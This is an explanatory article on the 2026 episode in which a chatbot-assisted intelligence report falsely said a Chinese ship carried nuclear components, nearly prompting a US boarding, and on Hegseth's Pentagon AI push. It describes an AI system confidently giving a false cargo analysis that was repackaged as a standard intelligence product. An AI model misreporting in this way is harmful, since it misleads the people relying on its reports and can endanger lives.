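# Hegseth's Pentagon AI push and the false intelligence report on a Chinese ship (2026)

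## What did CNN report about the Chinese ship?

In the spring of 2026, during a war between the United States and Iran, American forces in the Middle East prepared to board a Chinese ship. They were acting on a false intelligence report that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. An analyst at a special operations headquarters had produced the report with the help of an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. Officials discovered the mistake shortly before the planned boarding and stopped the operation.

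The episode became public on 18 September 2026, when CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), by Katie Bo Lillis and Zachary Cohen, which relied on unnamed sources. It soon led to an argument about Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had released a strategy for faster military use of AI in January 2026. He runs the US Defense Department, known as the Pentagon, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War. Any judgment of him depends first on what happened with the ship, and the CNN story is essentially the only account of that.

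The war was a few weeks old, or at most a few months. Carrier jets were flying in support of Operation Epic Fury, the American attack on Iran, on 3 March, the date of a Navy photograph in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). A two-week ceasefire followed in early April, but on 19 April US forces seized an Iranian-flagged vessel in the Gulf of Oman. AFP's *China denies US-detained ship in Middle East contained 'gift' for Iran* (2026) reported that President Trump said the vessel held "a gift from China", which Beijing denied. Nikki Haley, a former US ambassador to the United Nations, had linked the same vessel to shipments of chemicals for missiles. CNN's story was about a different ship, which was Chinese and which nobody boarded. But the episode suggests what American officers were prepared to believe that spring about cargo with a Chinese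 connection.

The analyst worked for Special Operations Command Pacific (SOCPAC), the Hawaii headquarters for American special operations forces in the Pacific. A different headquarters, Central Command, runs operations in the Middle East. So the analyst probably worked in a different organization from the people who would have had to act on the report, and far away from them.

A chatbot answers questions in ordinary language using a large language model, a system trained on enormous amounts of text to produce plausible continuations of the text it receives. Plausible answers are usually true, but false ones tend to come in the same fluent, assured prose. A false statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* notes at the start that newer models hallucinate less than older ones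 but have not stopped.

Signals intelligence is information that a government obtains by intercepting communications or other electronic signals, and it is normally secret. Open-source information is anything a person can get legally, such as news or shipping records. Analysts routinely combine the two. A disseminated intelligence product is an analyst's written conclusion, sent outside the office for others to act on. Its readers usually do not see the raw material, so they rely on the analyst to have checked it.

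### From the manifest to the boarding party

The trouble started with the ship's manifest, the document that lists its cargo. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) reports that the analyst asked a chatbot to analyze the manifest, and attributes this to all four of the people CNN cited as familiar with the episode. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), from the shipping news site gCaptain, reports that the analyst queried the chatbot with intelligence related to the manifest. An analyst who had the manifest could have checked the chatbot's answer more easily than one who had only intelligence reporting about it.

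In the wording that Raw Story quotes, the chatbot "fused together" open-source intelligence with secret signals intelligence from government holdings, and concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Smugglers are unlikely to declare nuclear components, so a conclusion like this has to be inferred from cargo that looks suspicious when compared with other information.

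It is unclear how the secret material reached the chatbot. The program may have searched classified databases itself and pulled passages into its answer, in which case the analyst might never have looked at the intercepts behind the conclusion. Or the analyst may have pasted the material in, and so had at least handled it. It is also unclear whether the chatbot invented a fact or joined two unrelated true ones. The Maritime Executive calls the error a hallucination, which is accurate if the term covers any false statement presented as fact, but does not explain how the error arose. None of the retellings gives the number of sources for this step.

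The analyst did not notice that the answer was wrong and used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. An officer who received a raw chatbot answer would know to be wary of it, but by Schuler's account, the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Here too, the retellings credit CNN without saying how many people described the step.

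The report then went up the chain of command. Lillis and Cohen wrote that it circulated across the US military, where it "immediately set off alarm bells". CNN did not report how many people received it or in which commands.

The military's response is the best-sourced part of the story. According to a long passage of CNN's text that the technology forum Slashdot reprinted in *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), all four sources said that the military made plans to intercept the vessel. Two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board it. One of those two and another source said that military planes were in the air.

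Officials did not dig deeper into the report until "just before the planned operation", according to CNN. They then found that AI had helped to generate it and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. Since officials had to discover the AI's role, the report presumably had no label disclosing it, or none that readers had noticed. CNN states the discovery as fact without saying how many sources it had for it. The two most quoted phrases in the story, that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war", both come from one person.

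### How good is the sourcing?

It isn't certain how many people talked to CNN. CNN attributes the detail about the aircraft to "one of those sources and another source familiar with the incident". The second person could be one of the original four or somebody new. *"Entirely False" Cargo Identification*, from the small newsletter Brittiney V (2026), takes the phrase to mean a fifth source. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits the aircraft to "the two other sources", as if the sources for the boarding party and the planes were separate pairs, which contradicts CNN's wording. On any reading that fits CNN's text, at least three people described forces in motion, and one of them described both the boarding party and the planes.

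Four or five sources is a respectable number for a story about a secret operation, but the strength of their evidence depends on how each person knew. It would be strong if they had watched the operation from different posts, but closer to the word of one source if they had all read or heard the same account afterwards. Readers can't tell which is the case because the published passages describe the sources only as "familiar with the episode", which is normal when reporters protect people who talk about classified matters. SOCPAC and the Pentagon gave CNN no comment, so there was no official version on 18 September to compare with the story.

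CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying, so the basis for calling the report false is unclear. Officials may have learned the true cargo and compared it with the report. Or they may have found that the underlying intelligence did not support the report's conclusion, which would have been reason enough to stop an armed boarding but would not by itself prove the ship innocent. CNN's statement that the chatbot "inaccurately identified" the material fits the first possibility better, but nobody outside the government can check this.

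According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before. If so, a series of errors could matter more than this one incident, but the claim is hard to assess without dates, places or a number for the earlier errors.

### What remains unknown

The gaps in the public account are large, and several of them bear directly on who was at fault.

- CNN did not publish the ship's name, flag or owner. A ship can be "Chinese" because it flies China's flag or because a Chinese company owns or operates it, and these may be different ships in law. With a name, outsiders could look up the vessel's route and port calls in commercial tracking data, which would be the simplest independent test of the story.
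- The real cargo is unknown.
- The date is unknown beyond "this spring" and "in the midst of the war with Iran". Hegseth was briefing reporters on the ceasefire on 8 April, so the episode could have fallen in the heavy fighting before it or in the uneasy period after.
- Nobody has said publicly who ordered the interdiction (the stopping of a ship at sea, usually to board and search it), how senior that person was, or which command the boarding party belonged to.
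- It is also unknown who caught the error and what made them look. A routine check before any boarding would speak well of the system. One officer with a hunch would not.
- CNN's account of the analyst covers the employer and the two uses of AI. Whether anyone else at SOCPAC read the report before it went out is not public.
- The chatbot has no name in the story, and it is not clear whether it was a commercial product or one that the government had built.

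Claude, made by Anthropic, could have written the false report, but the evidence doesn't establish that it did. Signals intelligence is classified, so an analyst following the rules would have needed a chatbot cleared for classified material. Fortune (2026) reported on 7 March that Claude had until recently been the only such model, and CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* cites two sources for Claude's use in the opening attack on Iran and afterwards. But "until recently" implies that by early March other models had clearance too. Trump had also just ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for the Pentagon to phase them out, so the military's tools were changing during the weeks in question. The analyst also may not have been following the rules. The categories "commercial" and "government-built" can overlap, because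 a chatbot built by a government office can run on a company's model.

### Did anyone else confirm it?

Many outlets carried the story within three days. KESQ, a California television station, posted copy supplied by CNN at 12:55 p.m. Eastern time on 18 September. Raw Story published its version by 2:07 p.m., and gCaptain followed at about 3:30 p.m. The Straits Times, Slashdot and The Jerusalem Post came next, and The Maritime Executive published on 21 September. All of these reports cite CNN for the episode and none cites a source of its own, so they do not independently corroborate it.

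The copies are useful mainly for CNN's wording, and some of them changed the story. Brittiney V's headline says the United States almost struck the Chinese ship, but CNN described preparations to board it. The Jerusalem Post says a special operations command analyst discovered the use of AI, but according to CNN, the analyst wrote the report and unnamed officials made the discovery. The Maritime Executive adds that the vessel "continued on its commercial voyage", which is plausible because nobody stopped the ship, but the article gives no source.

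## How close did the episode come to a war with China?

One of CNN's sources said that the false report "almost started a war". A war would have required American forces to board the ship, China to respond with force, and the fighting to spread beyond the first exchange. CNN's sources gave evidence only about the boarding, so any estimate of how likely the other two steps were has to be based on how China behaved in similar cases.

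The chance of war is the product of the chances at each step, so it could be small even if the boarding was very likely. As an illustration, if the boarding had an 80% chance of going ahead, a boarding had a 5% chance of drawing a violent Chinese response, and such a response had a 10% chance of leading to war, then the chance of war was 0.4%. If a violent response was six times as likely, the chance of war was 2.4%. War is improbable in both cases, but even a 0.4% chance of war between two countries with nuclear weapons is a lot to risk on an unchecked document.

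### Would the boarding have gone ahead?

It probably would have, if nobody had reread the report, because the boarding team was getting ready and aircraft were already up.

There are some reasons to doubt that the episode came close to war. Commanders often ready a team and launch aircraft before a final decision to keep an option open, and it isn't public whether anyone had given final approval. A proposal to board a Chinese ship would normally go to very senior people, who might have asked where the intelligence came from. An interdiction can also end without a boarding, because a warship usually starts by ordering the other ship to stop or turn back. During the blockade of Iran that began in April, Hegseth said that 34 ships had turned around without incident, according to Lopez, a military news writer.

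### The Yinhe standoff of 1993

The closest precedent dates from 1993 and did not involve AI. In July of that year, the United States accused the Yinhe, a container ship belonging to the China Ocean Shipping Corporation, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says* named the suspected cargo as thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride, both used to make poison gas. The evidence included a copy of the ship's manifest obtained by the CIA. ADST (2018), an association that records American diplomats' memories, reports that the supposedly "solid gold" intelligence went straight to the President.

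The US Navy followed the Yinhe across the Indian Ocean. *US thwarts 'suspicious' cargo ship* (Richards, 1993) reported that American warships had kept the ship from passing the Strait of Hormuz, and that the United Arab Emirates, under pressure from Washington, had refused to let it unload at Dubai. China insisted that the goods for Iran were paper, hardware and machine parts. "We're determined to inspect the ship," Secretary of State Warren Christopher said in The Independent's *US cargo threat*. But a senior Clinton administration official conceded that boarding it would be illegal, and the Navy did not board it. The ship spent 24 days in international waters, running short of fuel and fresh water. According to Chinese accounts, the Americans also jammed its satellite navigation.

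China eventually agreed to an inspection at Dammam in Saudi Arabia, where the ship docked on 27 August. A Saudi and American team searched the cargo and found "toys, ballpoint pens, and a lot of anodyne stuff", as quoted by ADST. On 4 September representatives of the three governments signed a statement that the ship carried no chemical weapons materials. Di Hua, a researcher at Stanford University, later argued that the two chemicals had appeared on the original manifest but that Chinese customs had restricted them. If he was right, the Americans may have relied on a real but outdated document.

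Beijing accused Washington of "hegemonism and power politics", as the Associated Press' *China Rebukes U.S. Error* (1993) reported. It demanded an apology and compensation but got neither, because the Americans maintained that they had acted in good faith. Chinese nationalism grew in response, and Chinese media later cited the affair as one reason the country built BeiDou, its own satellite navigation system. But Beijing did not use force. Communist Party leader Jiang Zemin adopted a policy of avoiding confrontation with the United States, although hardliners and some military officials thought his reaction weak.

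The Yinhe case is good evidence of how Beijing reacts to a long and humiliating accusation that turns out to be false, but weaker evidence of how it would react to armed Americans taking over a Chinese ship. China had special reasons for patience in 1993. Its navy could do little so far from home, and the Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship* noted how much the government cared about its Olympic bid, which was due for a vote on 23 September. The Americans also waited for permission before searching the ship.

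### Boardings in 2025 and 2026

American forces did board a ship with Chinese cargo in November 2025, a few months before the Iran war. Faucon and Seligman (2025) reported in *U.S. Forces Raid Ship, Seize Cargo Headed to Iran from China* that special operations forces boarded the ship in the Indian Ocean. They seized and later destroyed goods with both civilian and military uses that were on their way to companies that buy for Iran's missile program. Ward, in *Did US forces raid ship headed to Iran from China*, places the boarding several hundred miles off Sri Lanka and adds that the ship was free to continue afterwards.

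The November account rests on unnamed American officials who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. Ward's Reuters story only relays the Journal's, though SOFREP, a military news site, presents it as confirmation. The officials did not disclose the ship's name, flag or owner. The Maritime Executive (2025) identified the ship as probably the MV Honestar and described the cargo as components such as spectrometers and gyroscopes, which can make guided missiles more precise.

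The November raid makes the spring episode easier to understand. The waters off Sri Lanka fall within SOCPAC's region, so one of its analysts could have had a professional interest in Chinese cargo bound for Iran. The raid also gave officers a recent case in which a similar suspicion had apparently been right and a boarding had passed quietly. The public did not learn of the raid for about a month.

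Interceptions became much more frequent during the war. The United States began blockading Iranian ports on 13 April 2026, and S&P Global reported that it turned back 14 ships in the first 72 hours. China called the blockade "dangerous and irresponsible" (L'Orient Today, *FM spox calls US blockade of Iran ports 'dangerous and irresponsible'*). On the first full day, the Chinese-owned tanker Rich Starry left the Gulf through the Strait of Hormuz and then appeared to turn around, according to ship-tracking data cited in *China Calls US Blockade of Iranian Ports ‘Dangerous and Irresponsible’* (2026). The data do not show whether American forces ordered it back.

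The most violent case with a Chinese connection was the capture of the Touska on 19 April. Trump said the Iranian-flagged ship held a "gift" from China. The Navy blew a hole in the engine room before Marines took the vessel, according to *Trump says Marines have seized an Iranian-flagged cargo ship* (Price, Magdy and Metz, 2026). The Touska had called at Chinese ports, but Fox News found no public evidence tying its cargo to a particular supplier.

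Beijing's response was mild. A spokesperson expressed concern about the "forced interception", in the wording of Reuters' *China voices concern over US seizure of Iranian cargo ship* (2026). The next day, Xinhua's *China opposes malicious association after US seizes ship in Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reported Beijing's statement that the Touska was a "foreign-flagged container ship" and that nobody should link China with it. Beijing had used stronger language four months earlier, after the US Coast Guard seized the tanker Centuries off Venezuela, when it called such seizures a serious violation of international law, according to Xinhua's *China says US arbitrary seizure of foreign vessels serious violation* (2025). JURIST's *China condemns US seizure of Venezuela-linked tankers* notes that the Centuries flew Panama's flag.

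In all these cases, China replied with words. But none of the captured or boarded ships is known to have flown the Chinese flag, and CNN did not report which flag the ship in the spring episode flew.

### Why the flag matters

A ship on the high seas is under the authority of the country whose flag it flies. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a foreign warship may normally board it without that country's consent only in a few situations, such as when the warship reasonably suspects it of piracy or slave trading, or when the ship has no nationality. Suspicion that it carries weapons components is not one of them. If a warship boards on a suspicion that proves unfounded, and the ship did nothing to justify it, the convention provides for compensation. The United States has never joined the convention but accepts these rules as customary law.

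The United States can sometimes get consent for a search easily. Its agreements with several countries that register large numbers of merchant ships, including Panama and Liberia, set up a quick procedure for searching vessels suspected of carrying material for weapons of mass destruction. It has no such agreement with China. A Chinese-owned ship under Panama's flag could therefore have been fairly simple to search legally, while one under China's flag would have required Beijing's permission or a different legal basis.

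The war with Iran offered a different legal basis for boarding the ship without consent. The law of naval warfare lets a country at war stop neutral merchant ships outside neutral waters and search them for contraband, goods that would help the enemy fight. It also permits blockades that follow certain rules. According to S&P Global, a US Navy notice of 16 April said that American forces could seize ships carrying contraband to Iran "at any place beyond neutral territory", and its list of contraband included weapons, crude oil and steel. Parts for a nuclear weapon on their way to Iran would clearly have qualified. American lawyers could have defended a boarding on these grounds, though Beijing had condemned the blockade and would hardly have accepted the argument.

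The flag also matters politically. In April, Beijing could play down the Touska incident by pointing out that the ship was foreign. It would have found it harder to let the matter drop if the ship had flown the Chinese flag.

### Relations between Washington and Beijing that spring

Both governments were trying to keep the Iran war from damaging their relationship. In Reuters' *Trump says he asked China's Xi not to give Iran weapons* (2026), Trump said he had written to Xi Jinping asking him not to arm Iran, and that Xi had written back that China was not doing so. After the Touska's capture, Trump told an interviewer that he had thought he had "an understanding" with Xi, then added, "But that's all right," according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says China tried to send ‘gift’ to Iran* (2026).

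Trump met Xi in Beijing in mid-May, about a week after American forces fired on and disabled Iranian tankers. Hegseth also visited the city that month. The meeting went ahead even though the Chinese government had condemned a blockade and a ship sailing from China had been captured. The White House said both sides agreed the Strait of Hormuz must remain open, according to OPB's *Tensions flare near Strait of Hormuz as a ship is seized* (2026).

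These contacts would have helped in a crisis, since the two leaders had recently been in touch and each had something to lose. They could also have made a boarding more embarrassing for Xi, who would have had to explain why he was hosting a president whose forces had just seized a Chinese ship over cargo that did not exist.

### War or a diplomatic crisis?

According to CNN, as cited in Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), action against the vessel could have led to serious escalation and potentially an armed confrontation. The Jerusalem Post mentions officials who warn of "catastrophic miscalculations", but their warning is about military AI in general and is weak evidence of how close this episode came to war.

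Violence would most plausibly have started with the boarding. If the crew had refused to stop, the Americans might have fired on the ship, as they did on the Touska, and killed Chinese sailors. A Chinese warship might have been close enough to intervene. China has kept naval escorts in the Gulf of Aden since 2008 and has had a base in Djibouti since 2017, so it is better able to respond in the region than it was during the Yinhe affair. It could also have retaliated nearer home, where its forces are much stronger, for example by detaining an American vessel. The Americans would have found no nuclear components, which would have made it hard for either government to justify a quiet settlement.

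Still, two earlier incidents killed Chinese citizens without leading to war. In May 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington said the CIA had misidentified the building, an error similar to misidentifying a ship's cargo. Crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in China. Beijing suspended military contacts but did not retaliate with force. In April 2001 a Chinese pilot died when his fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan. China held the plane's 24 crew members for 11 days and released them after Washington sent a letter expressing regret.

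China was weaker then, so its restraint in those years is an imperfect guide. Its mild reaction to the Touska is more recent, and the May summit suggests that it still wanted to contain such disputes. It also had little to gain from a fight in waters full of American forces already at war. The Maritime Executive seems about right in judging that a boarding would "almost certainly" have caused a significant diplomatic incident, and that the mistake could have set off a broader conflict only "in the wrong circumstances".

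The United States came close to boarding a Chinese ship on false grounds, but the public evidence does not support the claim that it almost started a war. Boarding the ship would most likely have led to a bitter dispute over an apology, compensation and perhaps the May summit. War would look considerably more likely if it turned out that the ship flew China's flag, a Chinese warship was nearby, or the boarding team had orders to open fire on a ship that would not stop.

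## What was Hegseth's push to adopt AI?

In December 2025, the Pentagon opened a chatbot service called GenAI.mil to its whole workforce, and its head, Pete Hegseth, told everyone in the department to use AI every day. In January 2026 he signed the AI Acceleration Strategy, a set of orders and deadlines for bringing AI into most of what the military does. Both came before an analyst in the department wrote the false report on the Chinese ship. But much of what Hegseth announced had not happened by the spring, and American forces had a chatbot on classified networks before he signed the strategy.

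### The AI Acceleration Strategy

On 9 January Hegseth signed the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), a six-page memo to senior leaders. The Pentagon issued two related memos the same day, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight. On 12 January Hegseth presented the strategy in a speech at SpaceX's base in Texas. He wanted an "AI-first" military. He wanted staff to redesign their procedures as they would have designed them if today's AI had been available, rather than just add AI to existing work.

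Seven "Pace-Setting Projects" would lead the way:

- Swarm Forge pairs elite combat units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting with AI.
- Agent Network develops AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps, to help plan campaigns and manage battles, including attacks on targets.
- Ender's Foundry builds AI-assisted simulations.
- Open Arsenal aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".
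- Project Grant concerns deterrence, and its public description is too vague to tell what it does.
- GenAI.mil offers chatbots to three million military and civilian personnel.
- Enterprise Agents develops AI agents for office work.

The Pentagon listed Open Arsenal and Project Grant as intelligence projects, but neither is obviously related to writing intelligence reports. GenAI.mil is the project closest to what the analyst did.

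Each project had a single leader, who had to report progress every month and give a first demonstration by 9 July. Every service and major command had 30 days to name at least three more projects to speed up. Hegseth also wanted the newest commercial models in military hands within 30 days of their public release. He ordered officials to measure how fast they deployed AI, how much people used it and how it affected missions, and to base future funding mainly on usage and effect. Exercises that made no meaningful use of AI could lose funding. These orders gave commanders good reason to encourage the use of AI but less reason to ask how often it was wrong, because Hegseth's measures did not include error rates.

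Hegseth treated the department's own procedures as a major obstacle. A new Barrier Removal Board would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by statute, including many of the Pentagon's rules on testing software and approving it for military networks. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the "blockers", along with contracting and hiring. "You want to block? You can work somewhere else," he said, according to the Department of War's transcript, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*. The Pentagon's news service described part of the plan as "eliminating naysayers" in an article by Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. No public record shows that the board waived a rule about intelligence reports.

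The strategy also covered secret data. Hegseth gave the under secretary for intelligence and security 30 days to open intelligence data to AI in the same way as other military data, and warned that officials who kept refusing access could lose their jobs. This order may be more relevant to the ship episode than any of the seven projects, since the chatbot drew on secret intercepts, but it isn't known whether SOCPAC had changed anything because of it.

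Hegseth drew particular attention for writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means getting a system to do what people intend. If he meant this, he was accepting flawed AI in order to move faster. He may instead have meant agreement among offices, since the same thought in the speech comes straight after a complaint about "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years". Either way, he was telling his subordinates to choose speed when it conflicted with getting everything right first.

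In the speech, Hegseth redefined "responsible AI" as "objectively truthful" systems that the military uses securely and within the law, and the memo gave officials 90 days to write benchmarks for objectivity. His main worry was political bias, which he blamed on "ideological tuning". But a chatbot with no political bias can still misread a ship's manifest, and a benchmark for choosing models doesn't check each answer an analyst gets.

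### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil opened on 9 December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, promised that three million employees, troops and contractors would have AI on their desktops by the end of that week, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD initiates large-scale rollout of commercial AI models and emerging agentic tools* (2025). Hegseth wrote to the workforce that he expected everyone to "log in, learn it and incorporate it into your workflows immediately" and that AI "should be your teammate", according to Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*.

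By 1 May 2026, more than 1.3 million personnel had used the platform, according to the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. By the end of August the total was over 1.7 million, more than half the workforce, the department announced when it added Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. These figures count individual users, so they don't show how many people used the platform daily or what they used it for.

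In the spring, Gemini was still the only one of the three big chatbots on GenAI.mil. Hegseth had said in January that Grok would arrive later that month, and OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced on 9 February that ChatGPT would be added too. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, both went live on 31 August, seven months later than Hegseth had said Grok would arrive.

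The Pentagon grades its computing systems by the sensitivity of the information they may hold. Impact Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified information, Impact Level 6 goes up to secret, and Impact Level 7 is the department's label for more tightly restricted material. Gemini on GenAI.mil was approved for Level 5. The strategy promised the service "at all classification levels", but in Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), published at the start of May, a senior official in the Pentagon's AI office still described offering it at the classified levels as a plan.

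Secret signals intelligence was not allowed on GenAI.mil that spring, so the analyst must have either used a different tool for it or broken the rules. GenAI.mil, the best-known product of Hegseth's push, is therefore not the most likely source of the false report about the ship. However, his instruction to use AI daily could have encouraged the analyst to use whatever tool was available.

When the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, it announced free training and said that Gemini checks its answers against Google Search, which "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations" (Department of War, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform*, 2025). A web search can catch a mistake about public facts, but it is little help in checking a conclusion drawn from secret intercepts. Staff also received a list of prohibited uses, including evaluating threats without human validation, according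 to an anonymous source cited in Raw Story's *Explosive leak reveals shocking new use of AI in Trump's Pentagon*. Fortune (2026) later cited DefenseScoop's reporting that the launch was hasty.

### Chatbots on classified networks

Anthropic was the first AI company to put its models on the Pentagon's classified systems. In November 2024, two months before Hegseth took office, Anthropic and the software company Palantir announced that defense and intelligence agencies could use Claude in a system approved for secret data. By the time the Iran war began, commands around the world, including Central Command, were using it, according to The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026). Desmarais (2026) cites media reports that the military had also used Claude in the 3 January operation against Venezuela's leader, six days before Hegseth signed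 the strategy.

The Pentagon was also bringing in other companies. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, later cited reports of a February deal to use Grok in classified systems, along with an OpenAI agreement of 28 February (Warren, 2026). The Pentagon took its largest step on 1 May, when it announced agreements with SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Oracle joined shortly afterwards. The eight companies would supply AI for networks at Levels 6 and 7, for "lawful operational use".

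Lillis and Cohen dated the ship episode only to the spring, so it may have happened before or after the 1 May agreements. The agreements probably did not contribute to it. They can't have if the episode came first. If it came later, a company would have had to install its model, and SOCPAC would have had to start using it, within a few weeks. Federal News Network reported in May that nobody had said when the models would be available.

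The February deals are harder to rule out, because it isn't clear when they led to working software. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write that the May agreements raised the number of leading AI suppliers on the most highly classified networks from one to eight. If so, Claude was the only leading commercial model there until May. The analyst could still have used something else. SOAA, an association for special operations veterans, writes in *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier* that the Pentagon had several AI platforms at various classification levels before GenAI.mil existed, and that some users thought these older systems were more advanced.

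### "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's memo gave officials until 8 July to put the words "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. The clause lets the military use a model for any purpose the law allows, and the supplier can't add prohibitions of its own. The main argument for it is that elected governments, not software companies, should decide how to fight wars. The main argument against it is that the law has gaps. For example, Warren pointed out that no law forbids the department from using lethal autonomous weapons.

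Anthropic's terms barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to the court opinion summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to allow any lawful use of Claude. Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for foreign companies, and on 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion two to one on 25 September. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing among other things that the ruling conflicts with a California court's decision on a parallel designation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks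 D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The September ruling stands until the full court acts. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) judged a rehearing likely in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

The dispute has little direct bearing on the ship. Anthropic's two prohibitions cover autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans, so neither would have ruled out reading a cargo manifest. The dispute did lead to the wartime phase-out of Claude. Federal News Network reported that military users were slow to give up the chatbot because many in the government thought it was better than its rivals.

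### What began before Hegseth

Many of the Pentagon's AI programs and policies predate Hegseth, who took office in January 2025. The Pentagon published its first AI strategy in February 2019, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Unveils Its Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2019). Project Maven, a program that uses AI to find objects in images and other data, began in 2017. In February 2024, under Secretary Lloyd Austin, it helped choose targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria, a Central Command official said at the time. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, calls this the first such public statement about individual strikes. The data-sharing rules that Hegseth told officials to enforce date from May 2021. GenAI.mil came from the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, an office the Pentagon set up in December 2024.

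Some of the pressure for speed also came from President Trump. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, he called on the armed forces to adopt AI aggressively. The Pentagon described Hegseth's strategy as "mandated by President Trump" in *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*. In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that called for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to Kane and Chaudhry.

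Hegseth went beyond earlier administrations' efforts to promote AI by expecting everyone in the department to use it, backing that expectation with deadlines and money, and giving one board the power to waive internal rules. He also weakened the department's capacity for testing in May 2025, when he cut the staff of its operational testing office by about half and allowed seven days to carry out the cut. The Biden administration had paired its own push for adoption with written limits, including NSM-25, the 2024 memorandum on national security uses of AI.

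### What was in place by spring 2026

| Date | Measure | Position in spring 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024 | Claude becomes available for secret data | In wide use |
| May 2025 | Hegseth halves the testing office | In effect |
| 9 December 2025 | GenAI.mil opens with Gemini | In use, for unclassified work only |
| 9 January 2026 | Hegseth signs the AI Acceleration Strategy | In force |
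| 8 February | Deadline for opening intelligence data to AI | Past, compliance unknown |
| February | xAI and OpenAI reach deals for classified systems | Agreed, start of service unclear |
| 6 March | Pentagon orders the removal of Claude within 180 days | Under way |
| 9 April | Deadline for benchmarks of objectivity | Fell during the spring |
| 1 May | Pentagon announces agreements for classified networks | Possibly later than the ship episode, no start date |
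| 5 June | Trump signs NSPM-11 | Probably too late to matter |
| 8 and 9 July | Deadlines for "any lawful use" clauses and first project demonstrations | Still ahead |
| 31 August | ChatGPT and Grok join GenAI.mil | Not yet available |

By the time of the ship episode, the push to use AI was fully under way, but most of the new tools for classified work were not yet available. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon missed its July deadline for demonstrating the seven projects and made no statement about their status.

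### The argument for speed

Hegseth's case for adopting AI starts from the fact that an advantage in AI is worth little to a military that can't use it. Trump administration officials believe the United States leads China in AI by roughly six months, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But Kane and Chaudhry report that security approval for a system on a Pentagon network can take 12 to 18 months, and none of the department decision-makers surveyed in mid-2026 said it took less than six.

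If Chinese companies matched the best American models after six months and the Pentagon took a year to approve each new one, American troops would be using models six months behind what Chinese companies could already offer China's army. From this point of view, a 30-day limit is a sensible way to preserve American companies' lead. It also looks achievable for at least some models. A Pentagon official told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the department had recently integrated a version of Gemini within four days of its commercial release.

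The argument for adopting AI urgently rests on competition with China. The Cipher Brief argues that Beijing can put its technology companies to work for its military immediately, while Washington has to pass a bill first. According to The Decoder, Georgetown University researchers reviewed thousands of Chinese military procurement requests and found tests of AI for cyber defense, target acquisition and ship tracking, among other uses. Such requests show what a military wants to buy, which may be well ahead of what its units can use. The weakest part of the argument is the claim that China's forces will field new models without long delays of their own.

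Safety is also an argument for moving quickly. Newer models hallucinate less, so a rule that forces regular upgrades should prevent some errors. Slow adoption can also harm people. *Special operations commander says while AI could determine targets* (Toropin, 2026) reports that Air Force special operations troops used AI during the Iran war to convert top secret intelligence to a secret version within seconds, which made it easier to share with drone operators. It also quotes Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who thinks the public underestimates how cautious the US military is with new technology. She says commanders want their missions to succeed, which includes avoiding friendly fire and misidentified targets.

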